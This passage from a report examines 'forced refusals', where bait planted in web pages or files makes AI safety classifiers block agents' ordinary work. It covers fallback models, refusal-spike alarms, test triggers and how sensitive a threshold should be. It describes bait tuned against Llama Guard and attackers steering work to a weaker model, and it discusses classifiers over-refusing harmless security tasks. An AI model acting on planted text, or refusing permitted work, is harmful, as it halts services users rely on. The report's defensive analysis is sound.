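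Repeated attempts can also look like an attack. An OpenAI help page says that if an account has recently sent many requests on risky subjects, all its requests to certain models may get extra checks, whatever their subject. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. A deployer whose software automatically resends a poisoned page after a refusal could therefore lose access. It should limit the number of attempts and then set the item aside.

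OpenAI lets deployers attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, so that it can block one user instead of the whole organisation. This works well when a single user sends the bait, but innocent users could be blocked if the bait is on a page that many users' agents read. OpenAI also says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier.

An item that still has no verdict should go to a human reviewer or to a different kind of check, such as a pattern search. The reviewer needs to see the original file and why it was sent for review. The deployer also needs enough staff to handle the queue, because an attacker may try to fill it.

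### Switching to a second model

Anthropic offers the most developed automatic fallback of the three providers. A deployer can let Anthropic choose the second model according to the type of refusal, or name up to three models for the system to try in order. The response records which model answered. In Anthropic's own apps, switching is on by default, and after a switch the conversation stays on the less capable model. The user can switch back, but the text that triggered the classifier may trigger it again if it is still in the conversation.

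OpenAI's help page describes a manual fallback. While an extra check runs, the user may get the option to retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI promises not to switch models silently. This option doesn't help an agent working overnight with nobody watching.

Anthropic's automatic fallback doesn't cover batches or Claude Haiku 5.5, and model calls made inside an agent's tools need their own setting. Inspect, a testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers the same fallback, but the institute's *Fallbacks* warns that Inspect ignores the fallback setting when it reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Fallback starts only when a classifier refuses. If a blocking document makes the model itself decline, the refusal is treated as an ordinary answer and no second model takes over.

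Even when a service falls back to a second model, this helps only if that model answers the request the first one refused. Anthropic matches each model's safeguards to its abilities, so Opus 4.8 may answer a request about penetration testing that Opus 5 refuses, but both will probably refuse a request for nuclear weapon instructions.

How often switching to a second model restores service depends on how often the trigger also stops that model. With a correlation of 0.25 between models, about what Li and colleagues measured for their blocking documents, a trigger that works 20% of the time also stops the second model in 40% of the cases where it stopped the first, so switching restores the other 60%. If the trigger works two-thirds of the time, as their documents did on untested models, switching restores only 25%. Switching to a model like GPT-4o would restore nearly everything blocked by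 near-nonsense phrases tuned to Llama Guard 3.

The second model may also do worse work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, but the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 on its own passed 15.8% of the whole test, so the diverted tasks don't seem to have been unusually hard. An attacker might want this downgrade because the weaker model may miss malware that the stronger one would catch. Deployers should record which model gave each verdict and recheck the important ones.

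### Spotting a spike in refusals

Anthropic advises deployers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to raise an alert when the two counts differ. The difference is the number of requests that went unanswered. Deployers should also watch the number of fallbacks, since the two counts stay equal when an attack moves all their work to a weaker model.

A provider can compare refusals across customers, but it needs to know the normal rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier system.

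Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers who each send 10,000 requests an hour. At 0.05%, each customer should get about 5 refusals an hour. If refusals occur independently, the number varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of about the square root of 5. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off at:

5 + 3√5 ≈ 11.7, so at 12 or more refusals

Now an attacker plants bait that reaches 20 customers and causes 10 extra refusals at each. Across all customers, the provider expects 5,000 refusals and would set its alarm at about 5,212. The attack raises the expected total to 5,200, which probably won't set off the alarm. But the 20 affected customers now average 15 refusals each, and about 16 of them will exceed their own alarm thresholds. About 5 unaffected customers will also exceed theirs by chance. The provider can then compare the refused requests and find the passage that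 the 16 have in common.

This attack would have been harder to detect with the older classifier. At its 0.38% refusal rate, each customer would normally have 38 refusals an hour and an alarm set at 57, so 10 more would usually go unnoticed. Reducing ordinary false positives therefore makes forced refusals easier to spot.

Refusal rates vary by model and by customer. The 0.05% figure comes from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the classifiers, built to detect weapons-related requests, ran without blocking anything. Some of the requests they flagged may have been harmful. Fable 5's safeguards are much more sensitive. Anthropic's early figure, quoted by Interconnects, allows for fallbacks in almost 5% of sessions, though a session can contain many requests. A security company will also have more refusals than a bakery, so the provider should compare each customer's refusal rate with that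 customer's own history.

Comparing customers' text raises privacy problems. Anthropic's fallback system already identifies conversations by a hash, a short code computed from the text, without storing the messages. A provider could compare hashes of refused passages instead, but an attacker could avoid an exact match by changing a few words in each copy.

A second model could help check whether refusals are justified. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a test in which 19 large commercial models rated prompts tuned against a smaller classifier. The models detected between 49% and 96% of these prompts, and 15 of them raised no false alarms on 20 harmless prompts. The test was for dangerous prompts, whereas the sign of forced refusals would be many requests that the classifier blocks but the second model rates as harmless.

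### Test triggers and tests before release

A test setting that only the account holder can send would avoid the problem with Anthropic's withdrawn string. Some developers also need a trigger inside a document, to test what happens when an agent fetches a page that triggers a refusal. The provider could issue them a random string that works on one account and expires after a day. If the string leaked, it would stop only that account's services.

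Developers can do part of this testing without a trigger. Anthropic documents the format of a refusal, so developers can have a mock server return one and check how their software handles it.

Providers also need to test whether someone can make their safeguards refuse harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the ordinary conversations in WildChat, and had people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to jailbreak their systems. Both tests could still miss a weakness to forced refusals. Llama Guard 3, for example, rejected few harmless prompts until someone added a phrase tuned to trigger refusals. A suitable test would put bait and tuned phrases into files and web pages, attach them to harmless tasks, and measure how many tasks stop.

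Some features of the newer classifiers might help. One component reads the model's internal activity and, during training, averages its scores over a run of M word pieces:

average score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M) / M

A single word piece with an extreme score therefore has only 1/M of the effect it would have without averaging. Cunningham and colleagues added the averaging so that one stray word piece wouldn't cause a whole text to be flagged. It might also weaken very short attack phrases, but they don't report testing that.

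The classifiers also work in two stages. In Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them. Bait then has to trigger both to cause a refusal, but triggering only the first still increases compute use. In one version, the second stage handled about 10% of traffic and used about 23% of the compute, so an attacker who doubled the traffic reaching it would raise total compute use by roughly 23%.

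Anthropic asks for jailbreaks through its bug-reporting program for Fable 5 and has drafted a scale for rating their severity. According to Anthropic, a finding that gives an attacker no new capability gets the lowest rating and is not scored further. A forced refusal would therefore get the lowest rating even if it halted thousands of services. Forced refusals need to be rated separately, by how many services stop and how hard it is for them to recover.

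### How sensitive a safeguard should be

Most classifiers give each request a score and block it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes forced refusals harder to cause but lets more harmful requests through. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of defences on open models, one defence made Gemma refuse more than half of the harmless prompts that sounded sensitive, but it also cut the share of unsafe prompts the model accepted from about 11% to zero.

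The case for a sensitive safeguard rests on how bad the worst outcome could be. A forced refusal may lose a company a day's work, while help with a biological weapon could kill many people. For this reason, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic said in its August announcement that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong post, argues that users who complain about being sent to Opus for 5% of their requests should compare that with having only Opus, since Anthropic wouldn't have released the stronger model without the safeguards.

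The case for a less sensitive safeguard is that mistaken refusals affect some users more than others. Anthropic lists malware analysis, log analysis and incident response as harmless uses that its cybersecurity classifiers aren't meant to block, but says the safety margin may block them anyway. These are also the jobs in which a model is most likely to read text that an attacker wrote. Customers may respond by leaving. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards. A strict safeguard can't prevent harm by customers who have moved to a model with weaker ones.

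Both arguments have merit, but lowering a safeguard's sensitivity mainly protects against bait that resembles ordinary work. It does little about explicit bait, because a request for nuclear weapon instructions would still trigger a refusal at any threshold a provider would accept. Explicit bait calls for a safeguard that can tell a user's own request from one quoted in a file.

Better classifiers can also block fewer harmless requests while being harder to jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged less traffic than Anthropic's earlier one and was harder to jailbreak. Anthropic's August update sharply reduced biology fallbacks, and in September 2026 Axios reported that cybersecurity interventions would fall by roughly 60% for some users. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1 because that model is better at hacking, but says its safeguards cause fewer false positives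 than Fable 5's did at launch. When Anthropic announced the biology update, it said the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gave no figure for how many more it misses, so any loss of safety is harder to judge than the benefit to users.

A provider can also repair a shared safeguard for all its customers at once. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August, its customers didn't have to change their software. Repairs to an open guard model spread more slowly, because each deployer has to install the new version. According to its cloud documentation, Google doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model version it has already released. This protects customers from sudden changes, but those who need a better filter may have to wait for a new model or turn the existing filter off.

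A bad fix reaches every service using the model as quickly as a good one. When Anthropic blocked the reported "fix this code" technique, for example, it increased false positives in routine programming. A provider can reduce this risk by first running a new classifier on real traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did in the Sonnet 4.5 trial. The provider can then check whether the classifier would refuse a customer's ordinary work before it affects that customer.
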